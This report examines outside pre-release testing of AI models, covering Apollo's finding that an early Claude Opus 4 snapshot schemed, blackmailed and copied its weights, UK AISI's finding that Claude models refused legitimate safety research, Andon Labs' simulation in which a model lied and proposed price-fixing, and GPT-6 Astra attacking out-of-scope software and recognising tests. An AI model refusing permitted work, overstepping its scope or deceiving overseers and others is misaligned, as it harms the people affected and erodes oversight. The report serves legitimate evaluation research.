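The advice about internal use matters because developers' own staff use new models to write and run code before the public can. Anthropic did not address that part of the advice in its reply. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic mentions reviewing "actual internal and external pilot usage", so people were using some version of the model before release, but it does not identify the version.

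Apollo's advice covered only the early snapshot. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version on 22 May, so it did not overrule Apollo. Fortune (2025) correctly reported that the advice concerned an early version, but according to Apollo, some other readers misunderstood this.

### What Anthropic already knew

Anthropic wrote that the findings "largely mirrored observations we had made internally about this early snapshot", citing results earlier in the same chapter. In one test, the model had information that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair, and it often threatened to expose him. In others, it copied its weights to an outside server or continued what appeared to be an escape begun by an earlier copy of itself. These results resemble Apollo's, but Anthropic gives no dates for them and mostly describes them as behaviour of Claude Opus 4 without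 naming a snapshot. They show that Anthropic knew about this kind of behaviour when it published the card, but not whether it knew before Apollo's report arrived.

The claim is still plausible. Anthropic says it tested the model continuously during fine-tuning, and the company volunteered findings at least as embarrassing as Apollo's, including an early snapshot that tried to buy weapons-grade nuclear material in a simulation. Anthropic could easily have made the claim checkable by reporting, for example, that staff saw covert copying in 7 of 50 runs on a certain date, and by giving the date Apollo's report arrived. Without such a record, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's general honesty.

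"Largely" also implies that some of Apollo's findings were new, but Anthropic does not identify them. Sandbagging may be one. Anthropic reports that none of the snapshots it tested showed significant signs of sandbagging, based mainly on a review of transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, where it found no reasoning about hiding abilities. In one test, which asked for instructions for making influenza virus, a version of the model without harmlessness training planned to give less detailed answers in about 2% of transcripts because it considered the request harmful. Apollo instead gave the snapshot a reason to underperform by letting it discover that a high score would lead to its withdrawal, so its result adds to Anthropic's without contradicting it.

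The five ways in which a finding can be new give a mixed picture:

| What could be new | Was it new in this case? |
|---|---|
| The behaviour | Mostly not, according to Anthropic, though the sandbagging may have been |
| Its rate | Yes for Apollo's tests, but Anthropic published no figures from them |
| Its cause | No. Apollo offered no explanation, and Anthropic supplied one |
| Its comparison with other developers' models | Yes |
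| Its persistence in the final version | Only after release, when Apollo published its June comparison |

The comparison was probably Apollo's most useful contribution. Anthropic could see that the snapshot behaved worse than Claude Sonnet 3.7, but Apollo had also tested several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to o3, according to the list of assessments in its *Scheming research*. A developer that knows only that its new model is worse than its last one might attribute this to the general progress of AI. That explanation is harder to accept when no other company's model has performed as badly on the same tests.

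Anthropic had asked for help with blind spots, so independent agreement was useful even where the behaviour was familiar. The agreement seems to have been partly independent. Apollo Research says it did not know how Anthropic had trained the model or what safeguards the company planned, so Anthropic seems unlikely to have briefed it in detail on what to expect.

### Why the snapshot misbehaved

Anthropic attributed Apollo's findings "largely but not entirely" to the snapshot's excessive deference to harmful system prompts. System prompts are the instructions a developer or business customer gives a model at the start of each interaction. While investigating this deference, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out of training the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset, but it did not think the omission was the sole cause, and it made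 several other changes to training before the problem largely went away.

The admission is credible because it makes Anthropic look careless, although no outsider can inspect the dataset or confirm when the company noticed that it was missing. The admission also shows that a developer can know about a behaviour before it knows the cause.

Anthropic supports its explanation with a test in which system prompts asked the model to help sell sham medical products through an advice app. Early snapshots almost always complied, while the final model complied at the much lower rate of earlier Claude models. This is good evidence that Anthropic reduced deference to harmful instructions, but weaker evidence about scheming. The goals in Apollo's published examples, such as renewable energy and animal welfare, were not harmful in themselves, so a model could learn to refuse to sell fake medicine and still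 lie to protect a renewable energy programme.

Anthropic also criticised the tests. Most of Apollo's system prompts asked the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none resembled an ordinary request for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Artificial details, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", made it hard to estimate the risk in real use. These criticisms are fair, and outsiders can largely check them because Apollo has published examples of its instructions. However, the snapshot also schemed at least occasionally in almost all of the tests without such a nudge.

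The artificial setting doesn't explain the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 if both models faced the same tests. Anthropic conceded this, calling the increase dramatic and "highly concerning". An unrealistic test can give a poor estimate of how often a model will deceive customers but still detect that something has gone wrong in training, as it did here.

### Whether the released model was better

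Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It relied on similar scenarios from its automated behavioural audit, in which one AI model plays the user and tries different ways of provoking bad behaviour in another. Based on these, Anthropic believed the final model would behave "roughly in line with other deployed models" in situations like Apollo's.

Anthropic (2025) later disclosed in a pilot report on sabotage risk that Apollo had not shared the full details of its evaluations, so only Apollo could have repeated them exactly. Anthropic also disclosed that it had used the tools behind the behavioural audit to create a few dozen training examples. It argues that so few examples could not have distorted its later tests, and it saw no appreciable change even in the behaviours the examples targeted.

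Some other results in the system card fit poorly with "roughly in line". In the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 threatened the engineer in 84% of runs even when the scenario indicated that its replacement shared its values, and it did so more often than earlier models. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model no choice except blackmail or acceptance. Anthropic also acknowledged that the final model would usually continue an escape attempt that appeared to be already under way, because the company had added training against this only very late.

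In June, Apollo Research published its own comparison using seven tasks. With Anthropic's permission, it reported results from the snapshot alongside new ones from the released model. For each setting, Apollo classified each run as scheming or not scheming, pooled the counts across tasks, and estimated an overall scheming rate with a 95% confidence interval.

With no nudge or no goal, the scheming rate roughly halved from the early version to the released one, and the two intervals did not overlap. Five tasks improved and one got worse. With a strong nudge, four tasks improved and three got worse, so the overall rate did not change significantly, though pooling the tasks can hide large changes in opposite directions. Without a strong nudge, the released model still schemed more than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models.

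Anthropic's belief was therefore partly right. The released model was better in the setting where scheming is harder to excuse as obedience. Whether it was in line with other deployed models depends on which models it is compared with. It was not in line with the Sonnet models, but Apollo added that it wrote its original warning before testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that Claude Opus 4 may no longer have been such an outlier by June.

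The scheming rate fell when the system prompt was mild but barely changed when it was strong. If excessive deference to system prompts had caused most of the scheming, one might expect the fix to help most where the prompt was strongest. Perhaps Anthropic's training taught the model to refuse harmful instructions without making it less single-minded about harmless goals. Other changes between the snapshot and the release could also have reduced the scheming. Apollo tested only two versions, which differed in many ways, so its comparison cannot separate these explanations.

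A developer responding to a finding may claim that it already knew of the problem, that it knows the cause, that it has fixed the problem, or that it has shown the fix works. Each claim requires different evidence. Anthropic's records of what it already knew stayed private, although it did give METR the private version of Apollo's report. Establishing the cause would require an experiment that changes the suspected cause and little else. Anthropic published a before-and-after result for harmful instructions, but none for scheming. The claim of a fix was true of the fake medicine test, by Anthropic's own measurements, but only partly true of Apollo's. Anthropic never claimed to have shown that the problem was fixed. It wrote that it believed the final model's behaviour had improved and admitted that it lacked the results to show this, which accurately described its evidence.

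### Apollo's doubts about its own advice

In June Apollo Research wrote that it still did not know whether its recommendation had been right or overly cautious. It had based the advice on high rates of scheming with a strong nudge, some scheming in almost all tests with no nudge, and transcripts like the one from AgriLife, which seemed more harmful than anything it had seen before. But it knew nothing about the model's training, its safety classification at Anthropic or the safeguards planned for it. It also could not say how results from simple simulations would carry over to real use. A better set of tests was not ready in time for the snapshot.

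The tests also didn't separate a model's ability to scheme from its propensity to do so. Apollo had meant the strong nudge to override a model's own inclinations, so that the result would show only whether the model could scheme. It later concluded that this didn't work, because a capable model may understand that scheming would succeed and still decline. A model that schemes in 70% of runs is therefore not necessarily better at scheming than one that schemes in 30%. Apollo considers only the version with no goal a clean measure of propensity, and only one task had such a version.

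Apollo called its original wording a "soft recommendation" not to deploy the snapshot before further investigation and training, though the published sentence doesn't include that condition. It then offered new wording, in which it kept the statement that the snapshot couldn't cause catastrophic harm but warned that everyday users would probably encounter some deception. It recommended finding the origin of the scheming, especially in cases without a nudge, and doing further safety training before any deployment.

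The new wording is more useful because it gives a developer specific work to do. Anthropic could reasonably say it had already done much of that work, since it had looked for a cause and changed the training. However, neither version included a request to return the finished model for another test. If the recommendation had specified the tests to repeat and the result that would satisfy the tester, it would have been much clearer whether Anthropic had met it.

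### The missing retest and the risk of hidden faults

A commenter on Lovely's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it strange that Anthropic hired Apollo, received advice not to deploy the model, and then didn't hire Apollo again for the final tests. In a conventional audit of a computer system, when the auditor finds a serious fault, the owner repairs it and looks for the cause, and then someone retests that part, because a repair can fail or create a new fault. Anthropic ran its own follow-up tests, but Apollo had no chance to repeat its work before the model's public release.

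The best defence of Anthropic is that the stakes were limited. Apollo did not expect a catastrophe from the snapshot, and Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards than it had used before, although these mainly targeted biological weapons. Release also allowed anyone to test the model, and Apollo published its new results within a month. The commenter also argued that it is far worse that other companies neither admit such risks nor take reasonable measures against them. If critics punish the one company that publishes an uncomfortable warning, other companies will learn to keep theirs private.

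These points justify some tolerance, but a retest might not have taken long. Apollo's scenarios generate believable dates, and one transcript from the released model contains files dated 27 and 28 May, less than a week after the release. If those match the real test dates, Apollo needed only a few days to start producing results. The AgriLife transcript contains the date 29 April, which by the same reasoning suggests that Apollo was testing the snapshot about three weeks before release. Anthropic may still have been changing the model for most of that time, but a short test of the final candidate seems feasible.

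In its later work for OpenAI, Apollo Research tested versions of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 in early 2026 that it describes as near-final. It describes the version of GPT-5.5 it tested as a representative final checkpoint, which it compared with earlier ones. Testing late leaves a developer less time to act on the findings, so an early test followed by a short repeat is probably better. OpenAI's arrangements for GPT-5.5 seem to have come close to this.

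Critics also worried that the obvious faults had hidden subtler ones. An early snapshot that obeys almost any system prompt will produce many alarming transcripts, and testers with limited time may never investigate anything else. They may also attribute behaviour to this obedience when it has another cause. Once the developer has fixed the main fault, the others may be easier to find, but only if someone tests the model again.

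Anthropic did retest the final model itself in many different ways, including at least 20 hours of manual review of transcripts from several snapshots. In the pilot report, Anthropic says its evaluations after release generally agreed with the original assessment. But the most worrying thing it found later was a subtle fault that it had largely missed. Its first checks suggested that Claude Opus 4 responded well to users with delusions, because it challenged false beliefs early in a conversation. A larger investigation showed that the model became less reliable as the conversation went on and the simulated user kept insisting. Nothing suggests that the system prompt problem had hidden this fault, or that Apollo would have caught it, but it does show that extensive internal testing had not found everything. Apollo's June retest reduced this worry only a little, because it used the same simple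 scenarios as before.

### Outside testing in Anthropic's later system cards

Anthropic has not included the same kind of outside testing with every model since. It released Claude Opus 4.1 less than three months after Claude Opus 4. The alignment and welfare chapter of the newer model's *System Card Addendum* (2025) covers the automated behavioural audit, tests of misbehaviour by agents, and an update on the model's welfare, but has no section for an outside tester. A developer may reasonably test a small update less thoroughly, but this release was also the first chance to publish an outside test of scheming after Apollo's warning.

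Apollo evaluated another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025. Anthropic notes in the model's system card that third parties with access before release carried out some of the evaluations. Apollo reported that its tests of a snapshot found evidence of sandbagging and strong evaluation awareness. Anthropic also reported evaluation awareness in the model and, in its pilot report, called it a warning sign that future models might subvert such assessments. The two organisations' published results corroborate each other on evaluation awareness, but they don't show which organisation noticed it first.

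Later cards give outside testers more space. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on tests by UK AISI. Readers can compare it with *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the institute tests whether models sabotage safety research. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave separate sections to UK AISI, Apollo and Andon Labs, a company that tests how models run simulated businesses. UK AISI's section takes up about two pages and the other two about one page each, in an alignment chapter dozens of pages long. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment, so its section has no verdict to compare with Anthropic's. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic put a short section on external testing in the introduction.

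When Anthropic wrote in 2025 that Apollo's findings "largely mirrored observations we had made internally", it claimed to have seen much the same behaviour earlier. This is a stronger claim than the one in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, where Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its assessment. Findings can be consistent with an assessment even if the developer had never observed the behaviour, or if the two sides tested different things. "Corroborates" would mean that the outside result supports Anthropic's own, without settling who found it first.

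None of these phrases alone is evidence that the company already knew. In the invented case of the 18 rewritten checks in 3 of 40 runs, if Anthropic had recorded the behavior before the evaluator reported it, one sentence with those figures and the date would show readers what the company knew and what the evaluator added.

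## Findings the developer had not made itself

Outside testers sometimes find things a developer has not recorded, and occasionally the developer says so. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, contains two such findings, one from UK AISI and one from Andon Labs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains another. UK AISI saw the model attack outsiders in simulations, although OpenAI's own tests showed it respecting limits better than its predecessor.

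### Refusals to help with safety research

UK AISI found the refusals while looking for sabotage. Its testers had Claude models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage AI safety work. In the institute's case study, Souly and colleagues report no sabotage by Claude Sonnet 4.5 or a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. But both models often openly refused to do the work, for example when it would reduce a model's autonomy or contribute directly to their own training.

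An open refusal is much better than sabotage, but if a model helps with ordinary programming and won't help make other models less inclined to preserve themselves, it still slows down safety research in particular.

Anthropic writes that no employee had reported such refusals as an obstacle to work in Claude Code, its programming tool, apart from occasionally needing to change a prompt slightly. That exception may explain why the company didn't know how common the refusals were. An engineer who meets one can reword the request, get the help and forget about it, so some staff had probably seen the behaviour before, perhaps many times.

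Anthropic then wrote its own test to reproduce the finding. In each test case, a user sends a single message asking for help with a reasonable piece of safety research and describing their background and the larger project. The Claude 4.5 models refused about 60% of these requests. In one, the user wants to make test prompts look like real use so that a model can't distinguish the two. Even Claude Opus 4.6 refused this request, partly on the grounds that the work would undermine safety evaluations, although its purpose was to improve them.

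Anthropic also looked for the cause of the refusals. Rewording a request often got around them easily, and they seemed to come from phrasing common in attempts to trick a model, such as justifying a request in advance or giving a lot of unnecessary background. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity as it read the request about test prompts, and found signals associated with harmful and deceptive requests before the model had begun to answer. The company had worried that the talk of undermining evaluations was a cover story, but it found no sign of this, which supports the simpler explanation that the model mistook a legitimate request for a harmful one.

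If this explanation is right, Anthropic's test may exaggerate the problem, because every prompt in it includes the kind of background that seems to provoke refusals. The explanation might also account for why staff had so little trouble, since an engineer at work has less reason to justify a request.

### Why the two refusal rates differ

Anthropic set out to make Claude Opus 4.6 refuse safety research less often, and the refusal rate fell from about 60% to 14% on its own test. UK AISI tested an early snapshot of the model for three working days and found a smaller improvement. The snapshot refused in 26% of interactions, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5.

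The two tests are less comparable than their similar starting points suggest. Anthropic's test consists of one message and one answer. In UK AISI's case study, the model works through a longer task with simulated files, tools and sometimes a user, so it has more occasions to object and learns more about what the research is for. Souly and colleagues also chose research aims that had already produced unusual behaviour in earlier snapshots, which should give a higher rate than a broader sample of safety research would.

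UK AISI runs these tests with a version of Petri, an open-source program that works much like Anthropic's automated behavioural audit. The evaluator model, which plays the user and simulates the files and tools, can make a task more provocative than its designers intended. It was instructed to look for misbehaviour, and it sometimes turned a harmless task, such as improving a model's mathematics, into one about training models to do pupils' homework, which the tested models sometimes refused. The evaluator can also return to an earlier point in a conversation and try again after a refusal, so a single run can include both a refusal and a completed task. Souly and colleagues therefore count in three ways: by the last attempt, any attempt, and the average over all attempts. The summary in Anthropic's card doesn't specify which count produced the 26%, or whether the institute had changed its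 methods since the case study.

The gap might also reflect how Anthropic reduced the refusals. A developer that writes a test and then works on the problem tends to improve most on what the test measures. Anthropic doesn't explain its method, so outsiders can't tell whether it trained the model on requests similar to those in its test. The smaller improvement that UK AISI measured is better evidence that the change carries over to other situations, because Anthropic didn't write UK AISI's tasks.

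UK AISI also found that Claude Opus 4.6 still refused safety research tasks more often than the same tasks with an ordinary research aim. But it accepted users' explanations more readily, and often did the technical work while stating that it disapproved. The institute later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model, a check that was missing when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.

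Other results from the same three days surprised Anthropic less. UK AISI again found no sabotage. The snapshot mentioned the possibility of a test in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for both Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, but it was better at recognizing tests when the institute asked. Given two conversations, it picked out the test 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5 (guessing would give 50%). Given only one of UK AISI's simulated interactions, it identified the interaction as a test 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5 and 15% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic wrote that the institute's findings "largely corroborate our internal analysis", in which the model had also often recognized tests without mentioning it. UK AISI acknowledged that this makes the absence of sabotage less reassuring.

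### Lies and price-fixing in a business simulation

Andon Labs set out to measure ability with Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the best result to date, but Andon noticed that it did so partly by behaving badly, and more often than earlier models had.

The model lied to suppliers about exclusivity, deceived other players and took advantage of one who was desperate. It also invited a competitor to fix prices at $2.50 for snacks and soda and $3 for water. It told a customer she would get a $3.50 refund and then didn't send it. In its written reasoning, it went back and forth over whether to pay her, ignore her or falsely assure her that the money was on its way. It treated honesty as one of several factors to weigh, including the game time that answering more of her emails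 would use up.

Anthropic called these behaviours new and concerning. Its own automated audit, with about 2,400 investigations per model, had found that Opus 4.6 deceived users about as often as Opus 4.5 did. The two results are compatible, because a measure of how often a model lies to its user can easily miss lies it tells other people on the user's behalf. In Andon's simulation, the model was making money for the business that employed it, and its victims were mostly suppliers, competitors and customers.

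After the evaluation, Andon briefly shared transcripts with Anthropic on the condition that the company use them only to help diagnose the new behaviours. This condition let Andon show its evidence while keeping the test out of the training data, though the card gives no reason for it. The condition also seems to prevent Anthropic from using those transcripts to train the model out of the behaviours, so the company would need different scenarios for that.

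Anthropic's published account includes some striking quotations but doesn't give the number of runs, the rate of each behaviour or the figures for earlier models, so readers can't verify the increase that Andon reported.

In the simulation, Andon told the model it was "expected to do what it takes to maximize profits". Anthropic responded by warning developers to be more careful with such language than they had been with earlier models. It was unclear how much the wording mattered. Apollo's prompts for Claude Opus 4 raised the same doubt, but Andon's are closer to what a real business might write. Repeating the simulation with milder instructions would show how much of the behaviour depends on them. Anthropic reports no change to the model in response, so customers have to avoid the problem themselves.

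### GPT-6 Astra and the attacks on outside software

The next case began in July 2026, when UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, according to the UK AISI incident report, an AI agent took unauthorized action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had some of its safeguards off. The same month, OpenAI's agents broke out of one of the company's own cybersecurity tests and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

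UK AISI used these incidents to design a test for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. The main concern was supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that the real target depends on. The model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a target machine, and its instructions listed the parts of the network that were in scope. It usually started with a summary of failed attempts it had supposedly made earlier, in one case over more than 19 hours. Internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything the tested model could reach, so no real person or system was at risk.

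In a typical severe run, the model found that the target used a component with the same name as a real open-source project and, unprompted, proposed attacking that project. It researched the project's maintainer, wrote and tested malicious code, opened an account under a false identity and submitted the code with a misleading explanation. Sometimes it first offered useful contributions to win the maintainer's trust. In some runs it used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

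OpenAI's card reports this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs. When UK AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the behaviour occurred in 2 of 500 runs. On 28 September UK AISI published a revised version of the test with higher figures. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) found that Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, which they tested on fewer scenarios.

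| Version of the test | Instructions about scope | Scenarios | Runs with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, in the system card | Standard | Not stated | 60 of 499 (12%) |
| Early, in the system card | Internet more explicitly ruled out | Not stated | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
| Revised | Standard | Main set, apparently 90 | 29% |
| Revised | Standard | 10 with the most attacks in early tests | 26 of 50 (52%) |
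| Revised | Everything unlisted is out of scope | The same 10 | 4 of 49 (8%) |

UK AISI chose the 10 scenarios because Astra had misbehaved in them most often, so the results don't measure how often it would misbehave across a wider range. For the same reason, the difference between 2 in 500 and 4 in 49 shouldn't be read as a twentyfold increase. The useful comparisons are between runs of the same scenarios with different instructions. Clearer instructions cut the rate by a factor of about 30 in the early version and about 6 in the harder scenarios. The remaining 8%, or 4 cases in 49 runs, is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 20%, and the uncertainty is greater than that range suggests because the runs came from only 10 scenarios.

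Help Net Security's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), fits the 4 runs in 49 better than the 29% figure. In the main set, the instructions said which networks were in scope but not that everything else was forbidden. A careful human tester would still have understood that strangers' software was off limits, and Astra often seemed to understand this too. Its written reasoning frequently discussed the scope, and it sometimes attacked targets it had classified as out of scope. It reasoned that the attack was harmless, that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, or that no other route was left.

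In the 10 harder scenarios, Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always got the same automated reply, to use its best judgement, and treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A human who answered "no" might have stopped some of the attacks, but the test didn't include one.

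### How far the simulation explains the attacks

Astra often discussed whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes justified going ahead by saying they were artificial. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nobody can be hurt, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would act in the real world. UK AISI considers this the main limitation of the test.

The institute remains concerned for several reasons. Astra sometimes attacked a target after describing it as probably real. It also claimed to have spotted errors in the simulation that weren't there, as when it decided that a 64-character code was fake because it counted only 63 characters. The talk of a simulation may have been an excuse for the attack rather than its cause. The model also broke its instructions about scope, whether or not the victims existed.

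The early version of the test, used for the system card, contained more mistakes that a model could notice. UK AISI then gave the evaluator model better tools and more chances to correct itself. The published figure rose from 12% to 29%, though it should have fallen if artificial surroundings had caused most of the attacks. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the scenarios may have changed too. The card also doesn't specify how far an attack had to go to be counted among the 60, while the 29% includes only runs that reached the last stage.

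The comparison with older models has another weakness. To reach the last stage, a model has to write working code, open accounts and get past checks against automated users. Many runs ended because the model couldn't open an account before the time limit. GPT-5.6 Sol's 6% may therefore reflect a lack of skill as well as a lower propensity, and all the rates might have been higher with more time.

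UK AISI also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that OpenAI built to block such activity. This was the right choice for studying the model's own behaviour, but 29% is therefore not an estimate of what customers would see. Souly and colleagues think the filters would probably have stopped much of this activity.

### Why OpenAI's own tests pointed the other way

Astra did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own tests of whether a model respects limits. In the test most similar to UK AISI's, OpenAI set very difficult hacking problems and, as a shortcut, planted a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this infrastructure in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs.

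OpenAI and UK AISI therefore each gave the models nearly impossible hacking tasks, without the usual cyber safeguards. Astra looked far better than Sol in OpenAI's test but considerably worse in UK AISI's.

The shortcut in OpenAI's test was to break into one of two planted services close to the task, while in UK AISI's it was to go onto the internet and deceive a stranger. OpenAI's training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions across many tasks, and the company designed its test to see whether the effect of this training would carry over to a new situation. It seems to have carried over to the planted services but not reliably to open-source projects. The summary of failed work at the start of UK AISI's scenarios might also have made the model more persistent, though the institute saw similar behaviour in separate scenarios without such a summary.

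Both results could be distorted if the model suspected it was being tested. OpenAI found that Astra reasoned unusually often about grading or oversight in the hacking test, mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible. A model that suspects a trap may avoid misbehaving. In UK AISI's test, a model that thinks its victims are simulated may be more willing to attack them. Without a way to control what the model believes, it's hard to say which result is closer to its behaviour in real use.

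OpenAI's other tests covered more ordinary work. When a second AI model had blocked a command as unsafe, Astra never tried to get around the decision, while Sol did in 5% of runs. When the obstacle was an error message or a content policy, Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with simulated tools, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. These tasks are a large sample of how OpenAI's engineers use the model, but few of them would have involved 19 hours of failed attempts to break into a machine, so Astra's rates of one in 1,600 tasks and 29 in 100 runs can both be accurate.

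### OpenAI's response

OpenAI published UK AISI's findings in the system card on the day of release, with both run counts and the institute's caveats. This was more open than a general statement that outsiders had tested the model. But OpenAI doesn't say in that passage whether it had already seen the behaviour, whether it reproduced the result or whether it changed the model because of it.

OpenAI must already have known about the general problem, since its own agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. UK AISI's contribution was to show that a model OpenAI considered better aligned would still do something similar in a different way, and to measure how often.

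OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short version of the launch documents, describes Astra as stronger at "staying within its authorized scope" and cites the company's own tests. It doesn't mention UK AISI's finding that the model left its authorized scope in about one run in eight.

On 9 September OpenAI revised the card's alignment chapter, adding that the absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should weigh the results alongside the failures that remain. This fairly summarizes what UK AISI's test suggests, but OpenAI's note on the revision doesn't mention the institute, so OpenAI may have made the change for another reason.

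OpenAI also began monitoring all external use of Astra with tools for misaligned behaviour, as it already did internally. It says its experience with the model inside the company shaped this system, and doesn't credit the outside test. OpenAI regards the model's own alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer. Souly and colleagues put more weight on outer defences, concluding that isolation and monitoring are becoming critical because the model may attempt such attacks.

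UK AISI's later work makes this more pressing. In December 2026 the institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that Astra gained control of the research systems in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429.

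The test conditions helped the models, because their safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a configuration error gave them more network access than UK AISI had intended. The supply-chain attacks may have been news to OpenAI, but this result mainly corroborated the company's own judgement, since it had already placed Astra at its highest level of cyber capability in September.

### Looking where the developer had not

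The developers could have used every method behind these findings. Anthropic reproduced the refusals with single messages once it knew to look for them. OpenAI had already built a test of forbidden shortcuts, and could have added a shortcut that led to the open internet. The outsiders made these findings because they used the models differently. UK AISI asked Claude for kinds of safety research that may have been rare in Anthropic's daily work, and Andon put it in charge of a business with competitors.

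Two of the findings were also by-products. UK AISI was looking for sabotage when it found the refusals, and Andon was measuring profit. Both findings might have been lost under a contract that covered only the planned result. Anthropic gave UK AISI the Opus 4.6 snapshot for open-ended testing at the institute's discretion, and such terms leave room for unplanned findings. The testers still had to read the transcripts, because a final bank balance doesn't show at whose expense the model made the money.

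Outside testers look for weaknesses in security as well as in behaviour. CAISI and UK AISI both tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025, and that September UK AISI published an account of its voluntary work with OpenAI and Anthropic on model security. A security flaw is often easier to verify than a propensity, because the developer can repeat the attack to confirm that the flaw exists, and again after the repair to check whether the attack still works. With a propensity, a lower rate on the same test may only mean that the model has learned to handle that test.

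Unlike the accidental findings, the Astra test was built by UK AISI from incidents that had already happened. This is a good way to check whether a new model repeats an old failure, and the institute thinks it can do much more of it. But Help Net Security reports that UK AISI sees finding failures that no earlier model has shown as an urgent and unsolved problem.

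## How much time testers get and what a short test can show

Finding a failure that no earlier model has shown takes time, because testers have to invent new tests as well as repeat old ones. Most outside tests with published dates have lasted between three days and three weeks. Some ended without a conclusion, and results often reached the developer less than a week before release.

### Documented test periods

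*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack post by miclchen, collects dates that developers and evaluators had published up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen only spot-checked and corrected it, so the collection needs some care. But most entries quote the original report, and the dates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, match METR's published log. The table combines some of these dates with later ones.

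| Evaluator and model | Documented test period | Release |
|---|---|---|
| METR, o1-preview | 3 to 9 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 |
| METR, GPT-4.5 | 7 days | February 2025 |
| METR, GPT-5 | First snapshot 10 July 2025, preliminary results 1 August | 7 August 2025 |
| UK AISI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | From 22 September 2025, less than a week | 29 September 2025 |
| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | First snapshot 4 November 2025, preliminary report 14 November | November 2025 (METR's report is dated the 19th) |
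| UK AISI, Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 days from 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 |
| Apollo, Claude Opus 4.6 | Snapshots on 24 and 26 January 2026, length not stated | 5 February 2026 |
| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 | 2 to 9 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 |
| Apollo, GPT-6 Astra | 3 days, dates not stated | 3 September 2026 |

Testers sometimes had less working time than the dates suggest. Apollo has indicated that it had less time with Claude Opus 4.6 than the 12 days between the first snapshot and the release. A few testers had longer. Testers of Gemini 1.5 Pro had "a number of weeks", and OpenAI's outside testers seem to have had versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024. SecureBio had only eight days, but they ended two weeks before the date on OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which left OpenAI more time afterwards than most developers had.

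Charnock and colleagues describe testers' access as ranging from none before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days. The EU code treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most risks and methods. METR came closest to this with GPT-5. It received the first snapshot four weeks before release, but its evaluation took only three of those weeks.

With more time, evaluators could design tests for a particular model, debug them and run them again. Charnock and colleagues expect this to reduce the number of dangerous abilities that testers miss. The extra testing would also take up the developer's staff time and could interfere with the release schedule. The developer's own testers can start before a model is nearly final. Anthropic tested many snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 throughout its training, while UK AISI had three working days with one of them.

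### Two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how late problems with a model can shorten a two-week test. METR received an early snapshot on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR to treat the second as final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that snapshot and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. That left METR about two days to collect new results for the preliminary report it sent OpenAI on 14 November.

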